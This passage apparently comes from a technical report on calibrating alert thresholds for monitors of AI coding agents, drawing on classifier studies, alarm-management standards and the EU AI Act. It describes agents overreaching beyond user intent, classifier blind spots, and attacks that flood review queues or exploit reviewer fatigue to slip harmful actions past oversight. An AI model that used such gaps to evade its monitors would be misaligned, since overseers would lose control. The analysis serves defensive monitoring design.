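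Wickens and Colcombe's alert counts suggest one reason, though the researchers do not draw this conclusion themselves. With the narrower band, 42 of the 58 on-off alerts (72%) and 30 of the 42 red alerts (71%) were real, so a red alert was no more reliable than an on-off alert. Half of the amber alerts were real, so an amber alert gave the pilot no useful hint in the hardest cases. A grade helps people set priorities only if its levels differ as widely as the 41% and 2% in the session example.

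Colcombe offers another explanation, that the pilots had little need for a graded alert because their decision was simple and the traffic was always in view. This may be part of the answer, but Wiczorek and Manzey's likelihood alarm did best when participants could see the raw data. In an older experiment that Colcombe describes, by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), a four-level alarm made no difference to steering, but when steering was difficult, people handled the alerts better with it than with an on-off alarm.

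Low-grade alerts can also produce their own cry-wolf effect. If only one amber alert in 46 is real, operators will probably stop opening them. The monitor then has a wide band in practice, because nobody reads the two unsafe sessions a day that trigger amber alerts, even though the company's records include an alert for each.

### Soft flags and hard flags for drift

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) applies graded thresholds to drift in the AI agents that financial institutions use. Its monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers (embeddings) and measures how far recent reasoning has moved from an approved baseline. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 samples. The monitor can raise a soft flag or a hard flag, so a single reading over the threshold does not have to trigger an irreversible action.

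Mistakenly shutting down one agent would disrupt others because the agents depend on each other. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked six others that used its output, directly or through another agent.

The simulation also revealed an easy mistake in setting a band. A common way to calibrate a drift monitor is to split the baseline samples in half many times and measure the distance between the halves each time, which shows how large a distance chance alone produces. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the band this way, the monitor soft-flagged roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not drifted, because of a mismatch in sample sizes.

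Suppose the baseline has 500 samples, and the working monitor compares each new batch of 25 with it. For a single feature with a variance of 1, the difference between two halves of the baseline has a variance of

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008.

The difference between a new batch and the whole baseline has a variance of

1/25 + 1/500 = 0.042.

The second is about five times the first, because an average of 25 samples is much noisier than an average of 250. A threshold that 5% of the half-splits would cross is therefore too narrow for the small batches, since 39% of them would cross it even if the agent hadn't changed. Embeddings make this worse because the noise in each of their many features adds to the distance. With ten independent features, 97% of batches from an unchanged agent would cross the threshold.

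The remedy is to calibrate with the same calculation the monitor will use. In this example, that means repeatedly drawing batches of 25 from the baseline and measuring each batch's distance from the whole baseline. With this matched calibration, the monitor flagged none of the unchanged agents in the simulation and hard-flagged every agent that had drifted. This is encouraging, but Narayanan and Nagaraj created the drift themselves, and real changes in an agent's reasoning may be smaller or harder to tell from a change in its work.

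Someone also needs to deal with soft flags. If an agent can keep a soft flag for months without anyone reviewing it, slow drift gets flagged but still goes unaddressed.

### An automatic check before the person

When alerts are only graded, a person still sees all of them. Staged review adds a second automatic check that removes most false alarms before they reach a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage classifier of this kind. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

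| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the overreaching actions the first stage caught. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage would flag about 850 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones, so 1% of its alerts would be correct. After the second stage, about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones would still be blocked, so 17% of the blocks would be correct.

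Raising the first stage's threshold could not have achieved this. If its scores followed bell curves of equal spread, its d′ would be about 2.9, and a threshold strict enough to block only 0.4% of harmless actions would miss 41% of the overreaching ones instead of 17%. The second stage improves the result by examining each flagged action more carefully, and it adds little computation because it runs only on those actions.

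The 17% figure is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

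The classifier's input also affects both error rates. A version given the agent's commands without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's own messages and its command results to the usual input made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the agent's account influenced the verdict.

Work that one agent delegates to another needs extra checks. The second agent receives its task as though a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions when it finishes. If those actions look suspicious, auto mode gives a graded response, warning the first agent instead of blocking.

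Repeated blocks return the decision to the developer, as in the branch-deletion example. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier mistakenly blocks one in every 250 harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen. An approval request after three blocks therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake. Either way, the request deserves more attention than the routine prompts in the study of 1,053 testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Developers may not give it that attention, though, particularly if they chose auto mode to avoid interruptions.

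Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to guard conversations against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first check that uses little computing, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but the user never notices it, so the first band can be very narrow.

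### Why another test found more misses

An independent stress test of auto mode in 128 scenarios found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's figure of 17%. Both results can be right, because a miss rate depends on which dangerous actions the testers choose.

Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well also be harder for a classifier to catch. A stress test is designed to include difficult cases. If many of its scenarios depend on whether a vague request amounts to permission, they target the weakness behind most of the misses Anthropic found. Even Anthropic's own figures differ threefold between the overreaching actions and the artificial data leaks.

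The two tests may also measure different parts of the system. Anthropic's figures are for the classifier, but auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without consulting it. Suppose a third of the harmful actions in a test are edits of this kind and the classifier catches 83% of the rest. The whole system would then miss 1/3 + (2/3 × 17%), or 45%, of the harmful actions, even though the classifier misses only 17% of those it checks. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review and reverse them through version control. Counting every harmful edit as a miss is stricter, and it is the right approach if the edited file controls something outside the project.

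A company choosing between manual approval and auto mode needs to know how often auto mode would miss its own agents' mistakes, which neither test measures. The stress test is the better guide for agents given vague instructions on important systems. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Who checks what the first stage discards?

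The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flags. With ten dangerous actions in 10,000, the first stage would let through about 9,140 harmless actions and, on average, 0.7 dangerous ones. Someone reviewing those actions at random would have to read nearly 14,000 to find a dangerous one. A monitor that reviews whole sessions afterwards may detect some of the missed actions, but only after they have run.

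Security operations centres have the same problem on a larger scale. Their analysts investigate alerts from software that monitors a company's computers and network. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank, group or explain these alerts. Filtering, the first step, removes alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them, without changing the software that raised them.

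At one large site in the survey, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Suppose such a site gets 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, and a filter removes 95% of the harmless alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. Analysts then receive about 5,000 alerts, nine of them real. The tenth is among the roughly 95,000 that the filter discarded. If analysts checked 100 of those at random every day, they would take more than two and a half years on average to find one real alert.

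Companies often retrain filters on analysts' verdicts, which can make this blind spot permanent because analysts judge only the alerts that reach them. A filter that wrongly discards one kind of attack will therefore never be retrained on examples of that attack. Sending analysts a small random sample of discarded alerts would provide some examples, though very few when attacks are this rare. Running a different kind of filter over the discarded alerts would find more if the two filters tend to make different mistakes.

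Published research is little help in estimating how much filters miss in practice. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the core studies they reviewed tested a system in real operations, while many relied on public test sets or simulations. They recommend comparing filters at a fixed miss rate, testing each one on alerts newer than its training data, and reporting how its performance declines over time. A company that reports only how many alerts its filter removed does not show how many real threats the filter missed.

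### A threshold that follows backlog and reliability

The thresholds in a staged system can still be fixed, so the system sends people as many cases on their busiest day as on their quietest. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a threshold that changes with the queue's length and the AI system's reliability. Their results come from a mathematical model of a review team, not from observations of a real one.

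In the model, each case arrives with a risk score *s*. Cases above the threshold join a queue for human reviewers, and the rest go through automatically. The AI system's reliability, θ, switches at random between a normal state and one or more drift states, in which the same score means a higher chance of error. Letting a case through has an expected cost c(s, θ). Sending it to a reviewer costs c_h and lengthens the queue.

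Let V(q, θ) be the expected cost of everything still to come when q cases are in the queue. Letting the case through costs c(s, θ) + V(q, θ) in total, and escalating it costs c_h + V(q + 1, θ). The controller should therefore escalate when

c(s, θ) > c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)].

Wang and Rachev call the part in brackets the shadow price of capacity, meaning what is lost when a case takes a place in the queue that a later case might need more. A longer queue raises this value, so the threshold goes up and borderline cases pass without review. Drift makes it riskier to let a case through, so the threshold comes down and more cases wait in the queue until reviewers can deal with them.

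### When backlog and drift coincide

During drift, a company needs more review just as the extra escalations are filling the queue. An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000 if it goes through and a review costs $20. An action's score normally equals its true chance of harm, but during drift the true chance is three times the score. The shadow prices below are also invented, but they follow the pattern in the model.

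| Situation | Shadow price | Threshold score | True chance of harm at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, short queue | $80 | 1% | 1% |
| Normal, long queue | $380 | 4% | 4% |
| Drift, short queue | $130 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Drift, long queue | $880 | 3% | 9% |

In the last row, the threshold is the score at which letting the action through costs as much as reviewing it, which is (20 + 880)/(3 × 10,000), or 3%. Drift alone would have halved the normal threshold, but the backlog raises it to three times the normal level. The company therefore lets through actions with up to a 9% chance of harm, when on a quiet day it would have reviewed anything above 1%. This is the cheapest choice with its current reviewers, which is a good reason to add more or give the agents less to do.

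Wang and Rachev also prove that, past a certain combination of workload and drift, any threshold either breaks the company's safety standard or lets the queue grow without limit. Suppose the company insists that a person review every action with a true chance of harm above 1%, and that its three reviewers can handle 108 actions a day, as in the earlier example. In normal times, 90 actions a day exceed the 1% limit. During drift, the number rises to 240, which is more than the reviewers can handle.

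Five days of drift would leave 660 actions waiting. Once the drift ended, the reviewers could clear only 18 of these a day, so the backlog would take about 37 days to clear. If drift occurs during a share *f* of all days, the average demand is 90 + 150*f* actions a day, which exceeds the reviewers' capacity of 108 when *f* is more than 12%. Above that share, the backlog grows indefinitely, whatever order the reviewers work in. Changing the threshold would shorten the queue only by abandoning the 1% standard.

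In the model, the flow of cases can't be controlled. This makes sense for card payments or medical scans, but a company can slow down its coding agents. If a guardrail pauses some of them during drift, fewer actions need review, so the company can keep its standard, though some work is left unfinished.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that its controller detects immediately when the AI system starts to drift. Statistical drift detection can take days or weeks, and until the drift is detected, the threshold stays where it was or moves the wrong way. If drift also makes a monitor raise more false alarms, the queue grows, and a controller that has not detected the drift will raise the threshold as it would on an ordinary busy day. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire, so it overstates the benefit of sending them more cases.

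An attacker could also exploit a threshold that rises with backlog. Making an agent produce hundreds of borderline actions would lengthen the queue and raise the threshold, so a harmful action that scored 3% might pass when it would normally have gone to a reviewer. A ceiling on the threshold for irreversible actions would limit the damage, though reviewers would reach capacity sooner.

### Can operators learn a threshold that moves?

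The main objection to changing thresholds is that the operator has to know what an alert or a silence means, and that meaning changes with the threshold. In the example, silence means that an action has at most a 1% chance of harm on a quiet day and at most a 9% chance on the worst day. An operator who trusts silence equally on both days will trust it too little on the quiet day or too much on the worst day.

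People need time to learn even a fixed alarm's reliability. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier paper on the gauge experiment with 65 students, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey report how reliable the students thought their alarms were after 20 minutes and 32 failures. Students whose alarm caught 69% of failures put its reliability at 67% on average, but those whose alarm caught 94% put it at 87%. A developer who gets two alerts a day would need 16 working days to see 32, and the threshold could change many times in that period.

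The evidence is mixed, however. Onnasch and colleagues also cite experiments in which people adjusted well when an alarm's reliability changed.

One experiment suggests that the effects of changing automation depend on who makes the change. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) had students control water levels in simulated reservoirs while watching a set of gauges and another display. When a student's performance fell below a threshold, the computer could take over the gauges. Students then made more mode errors, responding to the gauges while the computer was handling them. These errors were most common when the computer also decided when to hand the gauges back.

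In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and left the students to do it, which reduced the errors. Another version switched only if performance kept changing after crossing the threshold. This improved performance without having the computer handle the gauges most of the time. Montgomery warns that systems of this kind can also flip rapidly between modes, a problem that a deadband would reduce. The computer changed who did a task, which is easier to notice than a change in an alarm's threshold, so mistakes about a moving threshold could be more common and last longer.

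The objection is weaker for staff whose whole job is to review a queue. They judge the cases in front of them and do not need to infer anything from a lack of alerts, so a controller can move the threshold without misleading them. The objection applies fully to a developer who works on something else and checks the system only when an alert arrives. That developer would find a few named settings, such as "normal" and "reduced checking", easier to learn than a threshold that moves continuously, especially if they have to confirm each change.

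## How tolerance bands are set

Somebody has to choose a threshold's first value, whether the threshold is fixed, graded or changing. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries start from the event they want to prevent. The same approach suits AI systems better than looking through the monitor's scores and picking one that seems high.

### From an unsafe event to a threshold

Suppose a company's coding agents sometimes upload files to outside servers, and the company wants to keep customer records from leaving.

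1. The team names the unsafe state and the response it needs. Here, an agent is sending customer records out, and the response is to hold the upload while a reviewer looks at the files. If nobody can say what the reviewer would do, the event belongs in a log and shouldn't raise an alert.
2. The team works out how much time there is to respond. The IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an international standard also called IEC 62682, distinguishes the alarm's setpoint from the consequence threshold, where harm begins. Detection, waiting, review and action all have to fit between the two. If the upload takes four minutes and alerts wait 11 minutes for a reviewer, a person can't stop it, so a guardrail has to hold it.
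3. The team collects scores from representative cases, meaning the same agents doing the same work. Ordinary traffic supplies the safe ones, including uploads that look suspicious but aren't. Unsafe ones come from past incidents and staged attempts. The scoring has to match the working monitor's, down to the batch size, or the band will be wrong from the start.
4. The team chooses the threshold, using one of the methods described below.
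5. The team adds a deadband or a persistence rule if the harm builds up over several readings. A rising average risk score can wait for a second reading, but an upload can't.
6. The team checks the load against review capacity by replaying the recorded cases in order and counting alerts, including those in the busiest hour. If there are too many, the team can improve the monitor, add an automatic second check, hire reviewers or give the agents less to do. Raising the threshold is also possible, but then the team should work out how many more unsafe uploads will get through.
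7. The team records its reasons, including the data it used, the error rates it expects, who approved the threshold and what would lead them to reconsider it.

### The cost-based rule

If a team can assign a numerical loss to each kind of error, it can calculate the threshold. Let F now stand for the loss from a false alarm (not the false-alarm rate), M for the loss from a miss, and p for the chance that a case with a given score is unsafe.

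If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is pM. If it alerts and the reviewer never makes a mistake, the only possible loss is a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The monitor should therefore alert when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

For the most dangerous actions, Turan treated a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. For actions that only needed approval, Turan set the ratio at 5, which gives a threshold of about 17%, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of action.

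Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer stops only a share h of the real events, alerting costs (1 − p)F + p(1 − h)M, because some of the harm happens anyway. Alerting is then worthwhile when

p > F / (F + hM).

In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With M still at 50F, these rates raise the threshold to 10.5% and 28.6%. The table applies these thresholds to the 10,000-session example, assuming a d′ of 3.6 and bell curves of equal spread.

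| Share of real events the reviewer stops | Alert when the chance of harm exceeds | False alarms a day | Unsafe sessions flagged, of 10 | Unsafe sessions stopped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 42 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 17% | 10.5% | 9 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 28.6% | 3 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

The worse the reviewer, the fewer alerts are worth sending. The rule finds the cheapest threshold for a poor reviewer, but the results can still be poor. In the last row, the company uses that threshold and still lets through 97% of its unsafe sessions. A calculated threshold of 28.6% is therefore a reason to change how the company reviews alerts.

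The rule also requires a true probability, and a raw score is seldom one. A team can estimate the probability by grouping labelled cases by score and counting the unsafe ones in each group, but it has to correct for the base rate. Suppose half of all test cases are unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 real sessions. If half of the test cases at a given score are unsafe, a real session with that score has only a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. That chance reaches the 2% threshold at a score where about 95% of the test cases are unsafe.

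### What the rule leaves out

People usually guess how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Turan says that the 50:1 ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would have changed the best policy. If a false alarm takes two minutes of work, a miss is equivalent to only 100 minutes of work at that ratio. Repairing a deleted customer database might take 200 hours, which would make the ratio 6,000:1 and the threshold about 0.02%.

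When the cost of a miss varies, the threshold should be based on the average cost, which can be far from the typical one. If nine misses in ten cost 10F and the tenth costs 1,000F, the average is 109F and the threshold is 0.9%. Using the typical cost of 10F would give a threshold of 9%, ten times too high.

The rule also treats every alert as separate, although each one can tire the reviewer and make later mistakes more likely. Let K be the expected cost of that extra fatigue. With a reviewer who is still fresh, the threshold becomes

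p > (F + K) / (F + M).

In Turan's simulation, each review past the reviewer's limit reduces the chance of stopping a dangerous action by two percentage points. If five dangerous actions are still to come and each miss causes a loss of 50F, one more alert adds 5 × 0.02 × 50F = 5F to later losses. That raises the alert threshold from 2% to about 12%. Wang and Rachev's shadow price makes a similar correction for the queue.

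Turan also simulated an attacker who exploits this fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. The simulated reviewer tired after 25 reviews. When the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

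### Actions that need an automatic block

The rule stops being useful when the loss from a miss is extremely large. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.001%. In the 10,000-session example, that threshold would produce about 3,000 alerts a day for reviewers who can handle 108. They would have to rush, so h would fall and the assumption behind the calculation would no longer hold.

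An automatic block takes none of the reviewer's attention, so it can have a much narrower band than an alert. The evidence on permission prompts also favours automatic blocking, since the classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

Even so, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, a high rate for an action that could destroy a company's backups. For a few actions of this kind, the company can withhold the necessary credentials from the agent instead of relying on a probability threshold. A person who needs such a deletion would make it through a separate process rather than by approving a prompt during a task.

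### A fixed limit on false alarms

Teams that can't agree on how bad a missed unsafe case is compared with a false alarm can instead limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many unsafe cases as that limit allows. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the test that catches the most unsafe cases for any permitted false-alarm rate. It divides the likelihood of the evidence if the case is unsafe by its likelihood if the case is safe, and raises an alert when the ratio exceeds a cut-off.

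Nobody knows the exact ratio for a coding session, so the team uses the monitor's score instead. It finds the score that only the permitted share of safe sessions exceed. In the 10,000-session example, a permitted share of 0.1% gives the wide band, which catches seven of the ten unsafe sessions.

This method doesn't require a base rate or an estimate of how bad each kind of error is, but the limit may be unrelated to the harm. A limit of seven out of ten might be acceptable for sloppy code but disastrous for stolen data. With a fixed rate, the workload also grows with the number of sessions.

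Turan applied the idea in reverse, requiring zero misses and then looking for the lowest false-alarm rate, which was close to 100% on that deliberately difficult set of actions. Requiring zero misses is fragile because one dangerous action with a low score can set the threshold for every action. It also doesn't guarantee zero misses later. The set had 83 dangerous actions, and catching all of them is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 3.5%.

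### A daily alert budget

An alert budget is based on how many alerts reviewers have time to examine. If they can examine 108 a day, they take the 108 highest-scoring sessions. For actions that can't wait until evening, the team uses data from recent weeks to estimate which threshold would produce about 108 alerts a day. In the 10,000-session example, the result is almost exactly the middle band.

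A budget prevents a growing backlog, but it fails when the number of unsafe sessions changes. Suppose 100 sessions are unsafe one day instead of ten. The 108 highest scores would include about 80 of them, and the other 20 would get no review. The number of alerts would look normal. The only sign of trouble would be that three-quarters of the alerts were real instead of one in 12, which the company would notice only if it tracked that share.

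An alert budget, which flags a fixed number of the highest-scoring sessions, can hide gradual drift. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and reviewers see the same alerts. A team that uses a budget should also count how many sessions cross a fixed threshold, even if nobody reviews them all. The budget also depends on how many reviewers the company chose to hire, so staying within it doesn't show that the company hired enough.

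### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guarantee about false alarms that holds whatever the distribution of the scores. The team collects n safe cases, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and chooses a permitted false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 999 safe cases and a permitted false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom. Another safe case from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It crosses the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

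The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the team might have drawn. With the 999 cases it did draw, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. A statistical tolerance interval, like the one based on 299 safe sessions, gives a stronger guarantee about the particular sample, but its band is wider.

A team can use the same reasoning to limit misses if it has examples of unsafe cases. With 40 examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, it would alert on any case that scores at least as high as the fourth-lowest example. The chance that a new unsafe case scores below that threshold is at most 4 in 41, or just under 10%. But if the 40 examples came from staged attacks, the guarantee covers only attacks like those.

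The method assumes that future cases resemble past ones. More exactly, it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. A new model, a new kind of task or an attacker who learns what the monitor catches can all break this assumption, and the monitor gives no warning when that happens. Repeated attempts within a session also break the assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies only to the false-alarm rate across all cases. If database work makes up 5% of sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 20%, the overall rate can still be 1%, with every false alarm going to the same few developers.

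Meeting a limit on false alarms is also no evidence that a monitor works. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet a 1% limit while catching only 1% of the unsafe sessions.

### How process industries manage alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have detailed rules for alarms because investigators have often named poor alarm systems as a contributing cause of major accidents. Three documents are especially influential. ISA published the ISA-18.2 standard in 2009, and the IEC 62682 standard is closely based on it. Both set out what a company must do. EEMUA 191, a guideline that an association of engineering companies first issued in 1999, also gives some advice on how to do it. Its latest edition covers the alarm life cycle in IEC 62682 (EEMUA, 2024).

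Dunn and Sands (2020), co-chairs of the ISA committee responsible for ISA-18.2, explain the standards in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*. An alarm alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A notice that a pump has started as planned is therefore not an alarm. In a process called rationalisation, a team examines every proposed alarm, removes those that don't fit the definition, and records the limit, priority, consequence, response time and required action for the rest.

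Rationalisation can do damage if it removes critical alarms. One of the two authors saw reportable incidents after a well-known consultancy did this at a plant. To reduce this risk, the standards require companies to control changes. The IEC standard has separate sections on documenting changes, removing alarms and detecting alarms that someone has suppressed without authority.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a chemical engineers' organisation, collects numerical targets from all three documents.

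| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, for each operator console | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stood for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms at low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

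The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends at fewer than five, so the definition includes a deadband. The priority split keeps urgent alarms rare enough to stand out. According to the guide, if a large share of alarms are high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities badly.

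These numbers are targets for large plants with central control rooms, and the guide says other industries should adjust them. IEC 62682 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it describes its summary of performance measures as recommended.

### What carries over to AI monitors

The definition of an alarm works well for AI agents too, since many events in an agent's log are worth keeping but few need a person at once. *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, points out that crossing a limit can record data or trigger an automatic action without being an alarm. An AI team can likewise choose to log an action, block it or call someone.

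Justifying each alarm individually is harder for an AI agent than for an industrial plant. A plant's pressure alarm has a known range of causes and a planned response, while a risk score of 85 could come from a deleted branch, a leaked password or a misunderstanding. A team can't plan a response to every command an agent might produce, but it can plan one for each category, such as uploads to unknown servers, and give each category its own threshold and priority.

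The alarm rate needs the most caution. One alert every ten minutes happens to match the review time assumed earlier, and might suit staff whose whole job is reviewing. A developer who got six alerts an hour would have little time left to write software. AI systems also act faster than most industrial plants. Pressure in a tank may take minutes to become dangerous, which gives the operator time to act, but an agent can delete a database table in less than a second. And unlike a tank, an attacker or a badly behaved agent might look for ways around the alarms.

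### Proposals to document error rates

Two proposals from 2026 would bring some of this discipline to AI. Sidhu and colleagues recommend permitted rates for both kinds of error and want organisations to record how many of each occur. They suggest recalibrating thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update or a change to a safety filter. The organisation would log and validate each recalibration. It could group or suppress alerts to reduce the load, but never in high-severity categories or for new kinds of anomaly.

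Sidhu and colleagues let each organisation set its own permitted rates. False negatives will be difficult to record, because the organisation has to sample cases that raised no alarm or wait for complaints. Complaints can be an important source of this information. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors found the rest.

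Regular recalibration can hide gradual drift, a risk the proposal doesn't address. If a metric drifts upwards by 0.02 standard deviations a day and the team resets the baseline every month, the team accepts another 0.6 standard deviations as normal at each reset. A moving-average baseline has much the same effect. A team can prevent this by comparing every new baseline with the original one and requiring approval once the total change passes a set limit. With a limit of one standard deviation, this drift would need approval at the second monthly reset.

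In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) notes that British regulators require financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. This is the most disruption the firm can accept, usually expressed as a length of time. Shelby argues that a time limit misses the typical failure of an AI model, which keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, a lending model may misjudge a new group of customers for months without any downtime.

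Shelby therefore proposes a tolerance for incorrectness as well as downtime, with a threshold at which the firm switches to a fallback, such as fixed rules or staff. The firm has to decide in advance "how bad is too bad". For example, a hypothetical lender might check 300 decisions a week and switch if more than 3% are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the check would raise a false alarm about once in 1,000 weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would catch it within a week 93% of the time.

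Shelby argues that a written fallback plan is not a control unless staff are trained to use it, and that firms should rehearse switching to the fallback. The proposal is also harder to carry out when another company runs the model and can change it without notice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has rules on human oversight and on monitoring after release, but these rules don't specify an alert threshold or a permitted error rate. The main rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

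According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
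- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 sets a number for oversight only in remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The article does not limit how many alerts one person may receive or set a deadline for responding to them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

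Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after release. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* says providers of high-risk systems must set up a process to actively collect and review data on how the system performs in use. The article sets no error rate. The numbers in Article 73 are deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

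The Act therefore leaves the choice of band to the provider, who must show that the oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining clear standards for "effective" oversight remains a challenge. Technical standards may eventually supply more detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

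That amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products. A coding agent used for ordinary software work doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk categories, so a company that runs one may never have to meet Article 14.

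## How tolerance bands are tested

A provider who has to show that human oversight is effective needs evidence about both the monitor and the people who respond to it. Recorded sessions and staged attacks can provide evidence about the monitor. Testing how people respond requires working operators and costs far more, so it makes sense to start with the records.

### Replaying past records

In a replay, the team runs old sessions through the monitor and counts the alerts that a proposed band would have raised. To compare two bands on the same sessions, the team only has to label the sessions where they differ. In the 10,000-session example, the middle band raises 109 alerts a day, including all 17 that the wide band raises, so the two differ on 92 sessions. A reviewer who reads those 92 learns how many more unsafe sessions the middle band catches and how many more false alarms it raises.

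A replay of a recorded session becomes unreliable once the new band would have changed what happened next. Suppose the old guardrail allowed a deletion that the new one would block. The rest of the recording shows what the agent did after the files were deleted, but a blocked agent would have tried something else. The team can therefore trust the first new block in each session, but not a count of three blocks in a row.

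### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the monitor scores live traffic alongside the existing system but sends no alerts and blocks nothing. This can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss, such as missing inputs or scores that arrive after the command has run. It also shows how many alerts current traffic would produce, but not how people would respond to them.

A short test run may not show whether there are enough reviewers. Three reviewers can handle 108 alerts a day. If the middle band averages 109 a day over ten days, with a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for the true average is about 95 to 123, so the true average could be above or below what they can handle. Narrowing the interval to five alerts either side would take about 60 days.

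A silent monitor may also detect a real theft, so the team should decide in advance how high a score must be to alert a person immediately.

### How many cases are enough

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent safe cases raise no alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to be 5% or less,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

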